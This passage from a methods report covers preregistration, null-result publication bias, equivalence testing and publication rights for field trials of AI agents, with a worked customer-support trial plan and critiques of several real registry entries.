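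The user uploads the plan and the paper and chooses what to compare, such as the primary outcome or the sample size. For each item, the software finds the most relevant passages in both documents. A language model then judges whether they match, and the user can click through to the exact quotations. In an invented diabetes trial, the software finds no deviation on five items, a deviation on three, and too little evidence on three. In one of the deviations, the plan specified the average change in blood sugar as the primary outcome, but the paper instead reports the share of patients below a threshold.

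Cummins and colleagues argue that when a chatbot is asked to compare two documents, its answer depends too much on the prompt and the model's settings. In a chat, a mistake about one item can also influence the answer about the next, so RegCheck normally judges each item separately. Cummins and colleagues consider the tool "generally very accurate" based on their own testing, but they have not yet published measurements of its accuracy. They plan to test whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

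Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on a narrower task in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*. They used three OpenAI models to compare the outcomes registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before each of 150 trials with those in the latest version of its entry, which included results. The system identified 195 of the 203 missing outcomes, 422 of the 431 added ones, and every change of rank, such as from primary to secondary. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

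The system was less reliable at judging whether an outcome's definition had changed. It flagged 97% of the outcomes that had changed, and 95% of its flags were correct. But 689 of the 821 outcomes it compared had changed, often only because researchers had added detail, so most flags would have been correct even if it had flagged outcomes at random. By these figures, it also flagged about 35 of the 132 unchanged outcomes, or roughly a quarter. At the same rates, if only 20 outcomes in 100 had changed, it would flag about 19 of them and 21 of the 80 unchanged ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

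The human raters also saw one model's answers while giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Accuracy could well be lower on papers, because a paper may spread the definition of an outcome across several sections, while registry entries have fixed fields.

*Analysis of clinical trial registry entry histories* describes a simpler program that lists every edit to a trial's registered outcomes, even a single added space, and lets the reader decide which edits matter.

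The support firm should run a tool like RegCheck on its draft report before publication. The firm can add items to the comparison, such as the agent's version, the comparison arm and who graded the tickets. If the draft is confidential, the firm can run RegCheck on its own computers. A person should check every flag and compare the planned and reported primary outcomes by hand, because the software may miss a change.

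### The plan's entry on changes

For the support firm:

- **Amendments.** We can amend this plan until the data office releases the list of arms. Each amendment is public and dated, and gives the reason and who had seen which data. The original plan stays online.
- **Who decides.** The study team, none of whom can see outcomes by arm. The vendor, the safety monitors and the monitoring committee can report a problem but can't choose the solution.
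- **Changed outcomes.** If we amend an outcome, we report the registered version beside the new one, with the same analysis.
- **After the release.** We make no more amendments. We report the registered primary outcome first, and label any alternative as exploratory.
- **Table of deviations.** We record deviations as they happen and publish the table in the main report, along with any decisions that this plan left open.
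- **Summaries and press releases.** These give the result for the primary outcome before any other. The vendor has agreed to the same rule in its contract.
- **Check before publication.** Someone outside the study team compares the draft with this plan, using RegCheck and then by hand. We publish the comparison.

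## Reporting null results

A firm can follow its plan and record every deviation, yet still mislead readers by never publishing the result. Firms are most tempted to withhold a null result, one that doesn't show the effect the trial tested for. If null results stay unpublished, treatments look better than they are, even when every published study is sound.

Suppose a vendor's agent really adds 2 percentage points to the rate of correct resolutions, and 40 clients each run a trial with a standard error of 2.5 points. About five of them will find a significant gain. Their estimates will average about 6 points, because an estimate must reach about 4.9 points to be significant. If only those five publish, buyers will conclude that the agent pays for itself. The average of all 40 trials would be close to the true 2 points.

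### Results that nobody writes up

To measure this bias, researchers need a complete list of studies, including the unpublished ones. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used such a list from TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. It traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 and found that researchers had published about 60% of those with strong results, 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results.

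Researchers had not written up 65% of the null results, which made up about four-fifths of the unpublished ones. Among the studies they wrote up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to the chance of publication. Franco and colleagues also classified 26 emails from researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen researchers believed that null results had no chance of publication, and nine had prioritized other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

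The researchers who expected rejection may have been right. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2024) compared how experts rated economics studies that differed only in their results. The experts rated null results as less publishable, less important and even less precisely estimated, and journal editors marked them down about as much as PhD students did. The null results that Franco and colleagues found in print may have done well only because researchers wrote up the most promising ones.

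The penalty for null results was larger when experts had predicted a large effect. This is a concern for studies of AI, since experts had expected AI to cut developers' time by almost 40% in METR's first trial. The penalty was also larger when the study gave p-values instead of standard errors, so a firm with a null result should lead with the estimate and its margin of error.

However, not all missing results are nulls. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) looked for the results of about 5,000 hypotheses that economists had registered with the AEA between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% of the hypotheses had public results, and about 64% of those public results were null. For studies with more than ten hypotheses, only 32% of the hypotheses had public results.

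The team then tested ways to get the rest reported. Emailing authors a blank results form did not increase reporting. Sending a form that the team had filled in with whatever results it could find raised the share of available results by about 6 percentage points. Also offering 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500 made no further difference. When authors explained why results were missing, the reason for about half of the hypotheses was that the intervention or data collection had failed or never happened.

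The support firm can apply both lessons by keeping its plan short and preparing the results table before the trial, so the data office only has to fill in the numbers.

### Papers accepted before the results are known

A registered report removes the editor's reason to prefer significant results. Researchers send a journal their hypotheses and methods before they collect the data, so they can still make changes that reviewers ask for. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

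*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of this gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. But a 96% success rate is hard to believe, since even if every hypothesis were true, tests with 80% power would fail to support one in five.

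The gap may be smaller in other fields. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that in sport science, 70% of registered reports and 86% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis. The sample included only ten registered reports, and chance could explain the difference. Across all hypotheses, the rates were 54% and 79%.

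Review before the trial takes time, which is a problem if the host will start only within a narrow window. Researchers don't have to choose a journal first, though. *Registered Report 2.0* describes a free platform, Peer Community In Registered Reports, that organises the reviews, and several journals have agreed to publish what it recommends. Even if a journal has agreed to publish the paper, the vendor may have a contractual right to stop it.

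### "No effect worth having" and "cannot tell"

A non-significant result may mean that the agent does nothing useful, or that the trial was too imprecise to tell. Economists often confuse the two. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, collected 279 claims of no effect from article abstracts in five leading journals, and more than 72% were made without qualification. Fitzgerald reanalysed the estimates behind 135 of the claims. Depending on the method, 36% to 63% of these estimates could not rule out effects above a fairly generous limit.

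Chen and Stratton's study of coding agents reports two null results, one more informative than the other. It found no significant effect on firms' total employment or on their number of engineers. The data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a cut of one engineer in eight would still be consistent with the estimate.

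An equivalence test separates the two kinds of null. The researcher chooses a margin, Δ, which is the smallest effect that would matter, and asks whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. The usual method, which the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains, uses two one-sided tests:

(estimate − Δ) / standard error and (estimate + Δ) / standard error.

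The first value must be below −1.645 and the second above 1.645, which is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test is one-sided and allows a 5% risk of error.

Suppose the support firm makes no adjustment for past performance and finds a gain of 1 point with a standard error of 2.5. The 90% interval is

1 ± 1.645 × 2.5, or −3.1 to +5.1 points,

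so an effect of 5 points is not excluded. With twice as many teams, the standard error would be about 1.8 and the interval −2.0 to +4.0, which does exclude it. The adjustment for past performance would achieve nearly as much with the original 40 teams. It lowers the standard error to 2.0 and the top of the interval to 4.3.

The conclusion also depends on the margin. This firm breaks even at 6 points, so an upper limit of 5.1 suggests that it shouldn't buy the agent. A client whose mistakes cost $24 each instead of $20 would break even at 1.20 / 24 = 5 points, so the same result would leave it unsure. If the margin weren't fixed in advance, a vendor could choose 5 points after seeing the result and call a disappointing trial "inconclusive". *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) warns that a margin that is too small leaves the test with little power, while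 one that is too large makes a claim of equivalence meaningless.

Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or the people affected what the smallest meaningful effect would be. For a decision about whether to buy an agent, the costs are a better guide. The standard benchmark of 0.2 standard deviations for a "small" effect, one of the limits Fitzgerald used, would be too large here. For an outcome with a 70% success rate, it is about 9 percentage points, which is more than the agent needs to pay for itself.

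Grading errors can also make a useful agent look useless. If they shrink any effect to 84% of its true size, a measured limit of 5.1 points becomes 5.1 / 0.84 = 6.1 after correction, and the firm can no longer rule out an effect of 6 points. The firm should correct the limit for grading errors before comparing it with the margin.

For corrected estimates, the possible conclusions look like this:

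| Estimate (standard error) | 90% interval | What the firm can say |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (2.0) | −2.3 to +4.3 | Any gain is too small to pay for the agent |
| +3 (2.0) | −0.3 to +6.3 | We can't tell |
| +3 (1.0) | +1.4 to +4.6 | There is a gain, but it is too small to pay for the agent |
| +7 (2.0) | +3.7 to +10.3 | There is a gain, which may or may not pay for the agent |

The firm can also calculate beforehand how likely it is to get an informative null. If the agent has no effect, the trial has roughly a 75% chance of ruling out a 6-point effect without the adjustment for past performance, and about a 90% chance with it. These figures ignore grading errors.

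### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A precise null can still be hard to interpret if the outcome had little room to change. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut the model off for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Access returned on 1 July.

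Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension as a natural experiment. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. The data came from GitHub, where some pull requests name the model that helped write them.

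The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days. Hua compared each user's rate in the periods with and without Fable 5, and subtracted the change among the other developers on the same days. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched to newer Claude models at five other releases. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

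Hua rightly emphasises that the data rule out a gain in merge rate of more than about 4 points from access to Fable 5. But the users' merge rate was about 92% during the suspension, so no model could have raised it by more than about 8 points. The data don't exclude a gain of 4.3 points, which would have cut the number of unmerged pull requests roughly in half.

A merge is also weak evidence of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The outcome therefore mostly measures whether developers were satisfied with their own code. Hua acknowledges that the estimates are too small if better models mainly help when someone else reviews the work.

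The merge rate also doesn't measure speed. In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 took just over half as long as people with an older model to reach the same result, and a saving like that could leave the merge rate unchanged. The number of pull requests merged each week would partly reflect the saving, but Hua had no reliable comparison group for that number during the suspension. After the other releases, the weekly number rose by 2.4%, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%, so a gain of 10% remains possible.

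Hua's best reply is to cite a measure with more room to improve. Automated checks, such as tests of whether the code runs, failed on 19% of the pull requests that had them. After developers switched to a newer model, this share changed by only 0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0). This is good evidence against a large improvement in the code developers submitted. But it comes from the five other releases, where developers chose whether to switch, and it can't show whether they finished sooner.

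The study supports a narrower claim than the one in its title, namely that losing Fable 5 for 19 days did not greatly reduce the share of work that its users were willing to accept. Nobody could have registered a plan before the order, which came as a surprise. But Hua collected the main data four months after access returned, and so had time to register the smallest gain that would matter and an outcome that could change enough to show it.

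### Who can stop publication

Hua used public data and needed nobody's permission. Most field studies of agents depend on a firm's private records, and the firm or the vendor may be able to block publication of an unwelcome result.

This happened in medicine with the thyroid drug Synthroid. By 1990 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, had found that it was equivalent to cheaper versions. The contract with the drug's maker required the company's written consent to publish, and the study did not appear until 1997. Software licences can have the same effect. Some database companies have long forbidden customers to publish performance tests without permission, so the support firm should check the agent's licence for such a clause before it plans a trial.

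Chen and Stratton had a better agreement with Jellyfish, which supplied their data. Jellyfish could review the manuscript only to check that it disclosed no proprietary information. The paper states this condition on its first page, as every field study should.

Firms have legitimate reasons for wanting some control, but narrower terms can meet most of them:

| The firm's concern | A term that addresses it |
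|---|---|
| The paper could reveal customers' data or trade secrets | The firm has 30 days to mark specific passages, but can't remove the main result |
| Competitors could learn that it bought a poor product | The paper doesn't name the firm |
| The researchers could make a mistake | The firm can comment on the draft and publish a reply, but the researchers decide what to change |
| The vendor may have released a better version since | The paper gives the version and dates, and the vendor can add a note on what has changed |
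| The result could affect a share price | The contract sets the publication date in advance |

The contract should state that silence for 30 days counts as consent, because a firm could otherwise block a paper by never replying. If the two sides disagree about whether a passage is confidential, someone independent should decide. The contract should also define "confidential" to exclude the agent's measured effect, or the vendor could claim the result is a trade secret.

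A right to publish is of little use without the data. A firm that dislikes the early signs could stop supplying records or end the trial. The contract should therefore require the firm to send the data to a third party throughout the trial, and let the researchers publish whatever they have if the firm withdraws.

### Making sure that results appear

Legal duties to report results help only if someone enforces them. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that US law required to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at that time the government had never imposed one. No such law covers an ordinary customer-support trial.

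The AEA's registry has fields for links to papers and data, but economists face no penalty for leaving them empty. This may help explain why more than half of the hypotheses that Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues checked had no public results. A registry could at least mark trials whose results are overdue, so that a buyer searching for an agent's name would see which results are missing.

Funders have more power because they control the money. The US National Institutes of Health requires the clinical trials it funds to post their results, and can withhold funding from those that don't. Franco and colleagues suggest penalising researchers who never write up a funded study. Funders could simply hold back the last payment until the results are public. This doesn't work when the vendor or the firm pays for its own trial, but large buyers could refuse to consider a vendor's evidence unless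 the vendor lists every trial of the agent and the result of each.

Journals that accept papers before the results are known remove one reason to withhold a null result, but only for researchers who apply. A firm can post a short report online the same day without a journal. Few researchers do this. In Springer Nature's survey *Current practices*, only 6% had posted null results as a preprint, while 32% had shared them directly with colleagues and 30% had submitted them to a journal.

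For the support firm, the most reliable solution is to have the data office publish the main result automatically on a fixed date. The office already holds the outcomes and runs the frozen code. The firm would then have to break a public agreement to hide a null result, which it could normally do just by not publishing.

### The plan's entry on publication

For the support firm:

- **Commitment.** We publish a full report by 31 October, whatever the result, and link it from the registry. It includes every primary and secondary outcome and all harms.
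- **Automatic release.** If we miss that date, the data office posts the completed results table on 1 November. We can't withdraw this permission.
- **Margin.** 6 percentage points, which we compare with the 90% interval for the effect corrected for grading errors.
- **Wording.** If the interval is entirely below 6 points, we write that any gain was too small to pay for the agent. If it includes 6, we write that the trial could not tell whether the agent pays for itself. If it is entirely above 6, we write that the agent pays for itself.
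- **Review.** The vendor has 30 days to mark trade secrets or personal data. No reply counts as consent. The data office settles disagreements, and the measured effect is never confidential.
- **Vendor's licence.** The vendor has waived the clause that forbids publishing tests of its product. We attach the waiver and the publication terms of our contract.
- **Replies.** The vendor can add a response of up to 500 words, which we publish unedited after the results.
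- **If we abandon the trial.** The same deadlines apply. We publish the reason and whatever results the data office holds.

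## Checking a registration: a completed example and real entries

The support firm's choices fit into a registration of about two pages. It files this version on 8 March, a week before the agent goes live:

| Item | What the firm registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | In written English-language tickets at this firm, teams with the agent resolve more tickets correctly than teams with their usual tools |
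| Dates | The data office assigned the teams on 1 March. The agent runs from 15 March to 7 June, and tickets close by 21 June |
| Data seen before filing | Tickets from before 1 March, and a three-week pilot in two teams that are not in the trial |
| Agent | Release 4.2 on a dated model version. Refunds up to $50, no memory between tickets, at most 30 steps and $0.40 per ticket. We publish the hash of the system prompt |
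| Changes to the agent | We accept a new model only if the vendor withdraws the current one. The main result covers all 12 weeks in any case |
| Site | The vendor asked 12 clients and three agreed. We were the only one with more than 20 teams |
| Arms | 20 teams with the agent and 20 without. Both keep their current writing assistant |
| Primary outcome | The share of 100 randomly drawn tickets per team that staff resolve correctly within 14 days. All teams have equal weight. Tickets still open, or waiting for a customer who never replied, count as not resolved |
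| Secondary outcomes | Handling time, reopened tickets, customer ratings and escalations, with Holm's method |
| Harms | Incidents in the graded tickets of each arm, and the highest rate compatible with the data |
| Sample size | The smallest effect that matters is 6 points. We can detect about 5.6 after adjusting for past performance |
| Graders | Four people from the training department, who don't know the arm. A second grader marks 400 of the 4,000 tickets. The minimum alpha is 0.70 |
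| Analysis | One row per team, adjusted for past performance, with a 95% interval. The data office runs the frozen code once |
| Stopping | We don't look at the benefits before the end. Three outsiders check incidents every two weeks, and either safety monitor can switch the agent off |
| Amendments | Allowed until the data office releases the list of arms. We publish a table of all deviations |
| Publication and interests | We publish by 31 October, or the data office posts the results on 1 November. The vendor supplied the agent free of charge. It can ask us to remove trade secrets, but not the result |

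The AEA registry's form has no fields for the agent's version, the data seen before filing, the graders, the stopping rule or the right to publish. The firm has to put those in the attached plan, so readers can't see any of them if the firm hides the plan.

### A checklist for readers

A sceptical reader can check a registration in the order below. If a failure is fatal, the reader should treat the result as exploratory, however small its p-value, though the result may still be true.

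| Check | Fatal to a confirmatory claim | Only weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Someone who shaped the plan had already seen outcomes by arm | The researchers registered after the start, but can show that they had seen no outcomes by arm |
| Plan | Neither a document nor the registry's own fields fix the comparison and the test | The plan leaves smaller choices open, such as what to do if a team disbands |
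| Agent | The claim is about a version that the study may not have used | Readers know the product and the dates, but not the version or instructions |
| Primary outcome | Two analysts could compute it differently, or the researchers chose it after seeing the results | There are several unranked outcomes, but the result survives a correction for all of them |
| Graders | People with a stake in the result knew the arm and made judgement calls | Nobody names the graders, or they had a stake but didn't know the arm |
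| Stopping rule | There was no rule, and someone who could see results by arm chose when to end the trial | There was no rule, but the trial ended on its registered date |
| Right to publish | The vendor ran several trials and released only some | The host could have blocked the paper but didn't |
| Deviations | The researchers changed the primary outcome without declaring it | They left smaller changes undeclared |

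In an AEA entry, the "initial registration date" is when the researchers submitted the entry, and "first published" is when the registry made it public, usually a few days later. Each public plan document also has its own upload date, which is the date to check for the plan.

A host's power to block publication matters because readers don't know how many trials are missing, although it doesn't change the p-value of a trial that was published. If a vendor runs five trials of a useless agent and releases only the best, it has about a 12% chance (1 − 0.975⁵) of getting a statistically significant gain to advertise.

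For now, readers have to do most of this by hand. RegCheck can compare a registration with a paper, but Cummins and colleagues list a tool for judging the quality of the registration itself as "coming soon".

### Four entries in the AEA registry

Bojinov (2026), in *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, registered a trial at a large company as entry 17902. Employees do test tasks with agents built on local knowledge, with a centrally developed agent, or with Microsoft's standard Copilot. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, tested AI coding tools on employees of an Indian IT firm for a day. Ali et al. (2026), in *AI Integration in Hiring*, are studying AI screening of job applications, along with AI training for the applicants. The table sets these beside the voice-interview trial by Jabarian and Henkel:

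| | Bojinov | Jabarian and Henkel | Bennett and colleagues | Ali et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 16 February 2026, a day before the start | 6 March 2025, two days before the start | 7 August 2026, the day of the start | 18 August 2026, 34 days after the listed start |
| Plan document | Hidden | Public, in two versions | Not public, but the fields give the hypotheses and model | None listed |
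| AI system | Microsoft 365 Copilot and unnamed agents | A "proprietary" model | GitHub Copilot with three Claude models, no versions | Unnamed |
| Primary outcome | "Quality of task output" | Nine outcomes, unranked | Share of points earned in hidden tests | Four kinds of score or ranking |
| Detectable effect | Blank | Blank | Blank | 0.40 standard deviations |

The gaps aren't evidence of bad faith, since the registry allows them and a host company may insist on confidentiality.

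Bojinov's entry passes the check on dates, but its public part leaves the primary outcome undefined. For how to measure quality, it refers readers to a document attached to the hidden plan. Two outsiders could score the same piece of work very differently, and they can't tell whether people or a language model will do the scoring. The entry also mentions four treatments but describes only three ways of working. The blank field for the detectable effect matters less, because readers can estimate it. With about 2,000 participants in four equal arms, the trial could detect a difference between two arms of

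2.8 × √(2/500) = 0.18 standard deviations.

Hiding the plan made sense during the trial, but the trial was due to end on 27 February, and the entry was last updated on 19 February. Until the plan is public, readers should treat any result as exploratory. If the plan has an upload date before the trial started and a precise scoring rule, the same result would count as confirmatory. Readers can request the plan through the entry's "Request Information" button.

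Bennett and colleagues also keep a document out of public view, but this does much less damage because they filled in the public fields precisely and defined the outcome better than most registrations do. Programs score the code, giving two points for each core-function test it passes and one for each unusual-case test. If a task has four core tests and two unusual-case tests, code that passes three of the first and one of the second earns 7 of the 10 points. A task with no submission scores zero. If the detailed test records prove faulty, the score becomes the share of tests passed, which is 4 of 6 in this example.

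Bennett and colleagues registered the study on the day the experiment began, and the registry gives no time of day, so readers can't tell whether any scores already existed. The plan tests each of nine hypotheses separately in two blocks of tasks, which makes at least 18 tests, and the entry's public fields contain no correction for multiple testing. More than a third of the employees have jobs that don't involve coding. The researchers never assigned any of them to work without AI and instead assumed they would score zero without it. The comparison is randomized only for the programmers, so readers should look for their results separately.

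Ali et al. registered on 18 August, after the listed start of 15 July. The ethics approval dates from 27 July, so the trial may have begun later than planned, but the entry doesn't show whether anyone had seen scores before registration. The stated detectable effect of 0.40 standard deviations is also puzzling, because with 326 applicants in each arm, the usual calculation gives about 0.22 for a comparison of two arms. The higher figure must rest on assumptions that the entry doesn't give, such as many applicants dropping out.

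A more serious problem is that one of the treatments is whether a human or an AI screens applicants, and one of the primary outcomes is the score that "both human and AI evaluators" give to their CVs. The entry doesn't specify whether every CV gets both scores or the AI scores CVs only in its own arms. In the latter case, a difference in scores may just show that the AI grades more generously. The researchers can avoid this if every CV gets both scores, by comparing scores from the same kind of evaluator.

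Ali et al. can still run a confirmatory test because the intervention continues until May 2027 and the recruitment system randomizes each hiring cycle separately. They could publish a full plan now and apply it only to cycles that start afterwards.

### Comparing the voice-interview trial with its plan

The voice trial is the only one of the four whose plan anyone can download, so readers can check it in more detail. Jabarian and Henkel say in the plan that they had already analysed most of the outcomes in data from earlier applicants, to make sure the data were good enough, but they don't report what they found. They also don't give the agent's version or instructions, so another firm couldn't set up the same interviewer.

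The recruiters who decided on job offers read the transcript and heard the recording, so they could probably tell whether the AI had conducted the interview. This weakness is unlikely to explain the result, because few recruiters had expected AI interviews to lead to more offers, so any bias would more likely have worked against the AI.

The stopping rule let the company end data collection by refusing the researchers access to the data, and the plan doesn't mention a right to publish. The researchers could also extend the trial if applications were "unexpectedly low", but the plan gives no threshold for this.

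The end date in Jabarian and Henkel's entry moved from 8 May 2025 in the first version to 8 June in the current one. The change probably corrects an error rather than extending the trial. The plan described a three-month trial but gave its dates as 7 March to 7 May, which is two months. The expected sample of 27,000 applications, at 9,000 a month, also implies three months. The researchers uploaded a "corrected" plan on 25 March, 17 days after the start, which probably fixes the same error. Readers can check this by comparing the original and corrected plans.

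The trial had 70,884 applications, far more than expected. This isn't a deviation, because the plan fixed the trial's length and warned that the number of applications could be much higher or lower. A low number could have justified extending the trial, but this one couldn't.

The current entry lists the intervention as not completed and does not link to a paper, although Jabarian and Henkel released results in 2025. A buyer who found only the entry would think the trial was still running.

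### Late registrations and missing links

Cornelißen notes that 17 of the 50 participants in the trial of practitioners working with Claude Code had started before the researchers registered the plan on OSF. Participants followed the agent on about 172 of 200 analytical choices. Even if the first 17 had followed it every time (68 of 68), the other 33 would have followed it on 104 of 132, or 79%, still well above chance. The late filing therefore can't account for the main result, though it leaves more doubt about the weaker ones.

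The trial does well on the last check, because Herdağdelen and colleagues report all four registered tests. The public summary, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), leads with the result of the first test.

The trial that gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code is harder to check. Anthropic announced it in May 2026, while it was still running, and promised to publish the results, which it later did. But the announcement gives no registration number and doesn't name a primary outcome. It covers several measures of output, including projects started, working papers, grant proposals and journal submissions. Readers can't tell from the announcement alone whether the extra projects or the lack of extra papers answered the main question. The trial may well be registered, and a link to the registration would let readers check.

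MIT disclosed in its recruitment notice that Anthropic donated the accounts. The results Anthropic published in December also include quality scores from an LLM grader, for researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. Readers should check which company's model produced those scores, since Anthropic sells the most widely used agent in the study.

### Three levels of registration

A claim that an agent is safe needs a more thorough registration than a vendor's blog post. The levels below are a proposal that no registry or journal has adopted. The times are rough estimates for a trial the size of the support firm's.

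| Claim | What to register | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Any public claim | The arms, one primary outcome that outsiders can compute, the main test, the AI product and the end date, all before anyone who shapes the plan has seen outcomes by arm | One or two days |
| A claim meant to guide purchases or policy | Also the agent's version and limits, the smallest effect that matters, blinded graders with no stake, a measure of their agreement, tested code, a stopping rule, the right to publish, and every other trial of the agent by the same firm or vendor | About ten weeks for one person |
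| A safety claim | Also the highest acceptable rate of harm, graders chosen by a third party that holds the logs, automatic publication, and a new test after any major change to the agent | At least nine more months for one person, mostly grading |

The lowest level is deliberately easy to meet, because a demanding minimum would discourage small firms from registering at all. Bennett and colleagues' entry would meet it if they filed before any scores existed. The voice trial fails to meet it mainly because the plan doesn't rank its nine outcomes, although its main result would remain significant after correcting for all nine. Judging by what is public, none of the four AEA entries reaches the middle level.

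Most of the work at the middle level is grading. The support firm has to mark the trial's 4,000 tickets anyway. On top of that, it marks 4,000 old tickets to measure past performance and gives 400 tickets a second mark. Its four graders each practise on 300 tickets, and two specialists each mark another 300 to estimate the graders' errors. That makes

4,000 + 400 + (4 × 300) + (2 × 300) = 6,200 extra marks.

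At three minutes each, the tickets take 310 hours to grade, or about eight working weeks. Writing the plan and testing the code might take another two weeks. A firm could save most of this time by not grading old tickets, but it would then be unable to adjust for past performance, and the study could no longer reliably detect a 6-point effect.

Safety claims take more work to support because serious harms are rare. Suppose the vendor wants to claim that its agent discloses another customer's data in fewer than one ticket in 10,000. By the rule of three, it would need 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 independent tickets with no disclosures. Reading them would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months for one person, and the vendor would need even more tickets because mistakes within a team tend to be similar. Software could search the tickets much faster, but people would first have to measure how many disclosures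 it misses. A firm that can't do this work can still report the incidents it found, without calling the agent safe.
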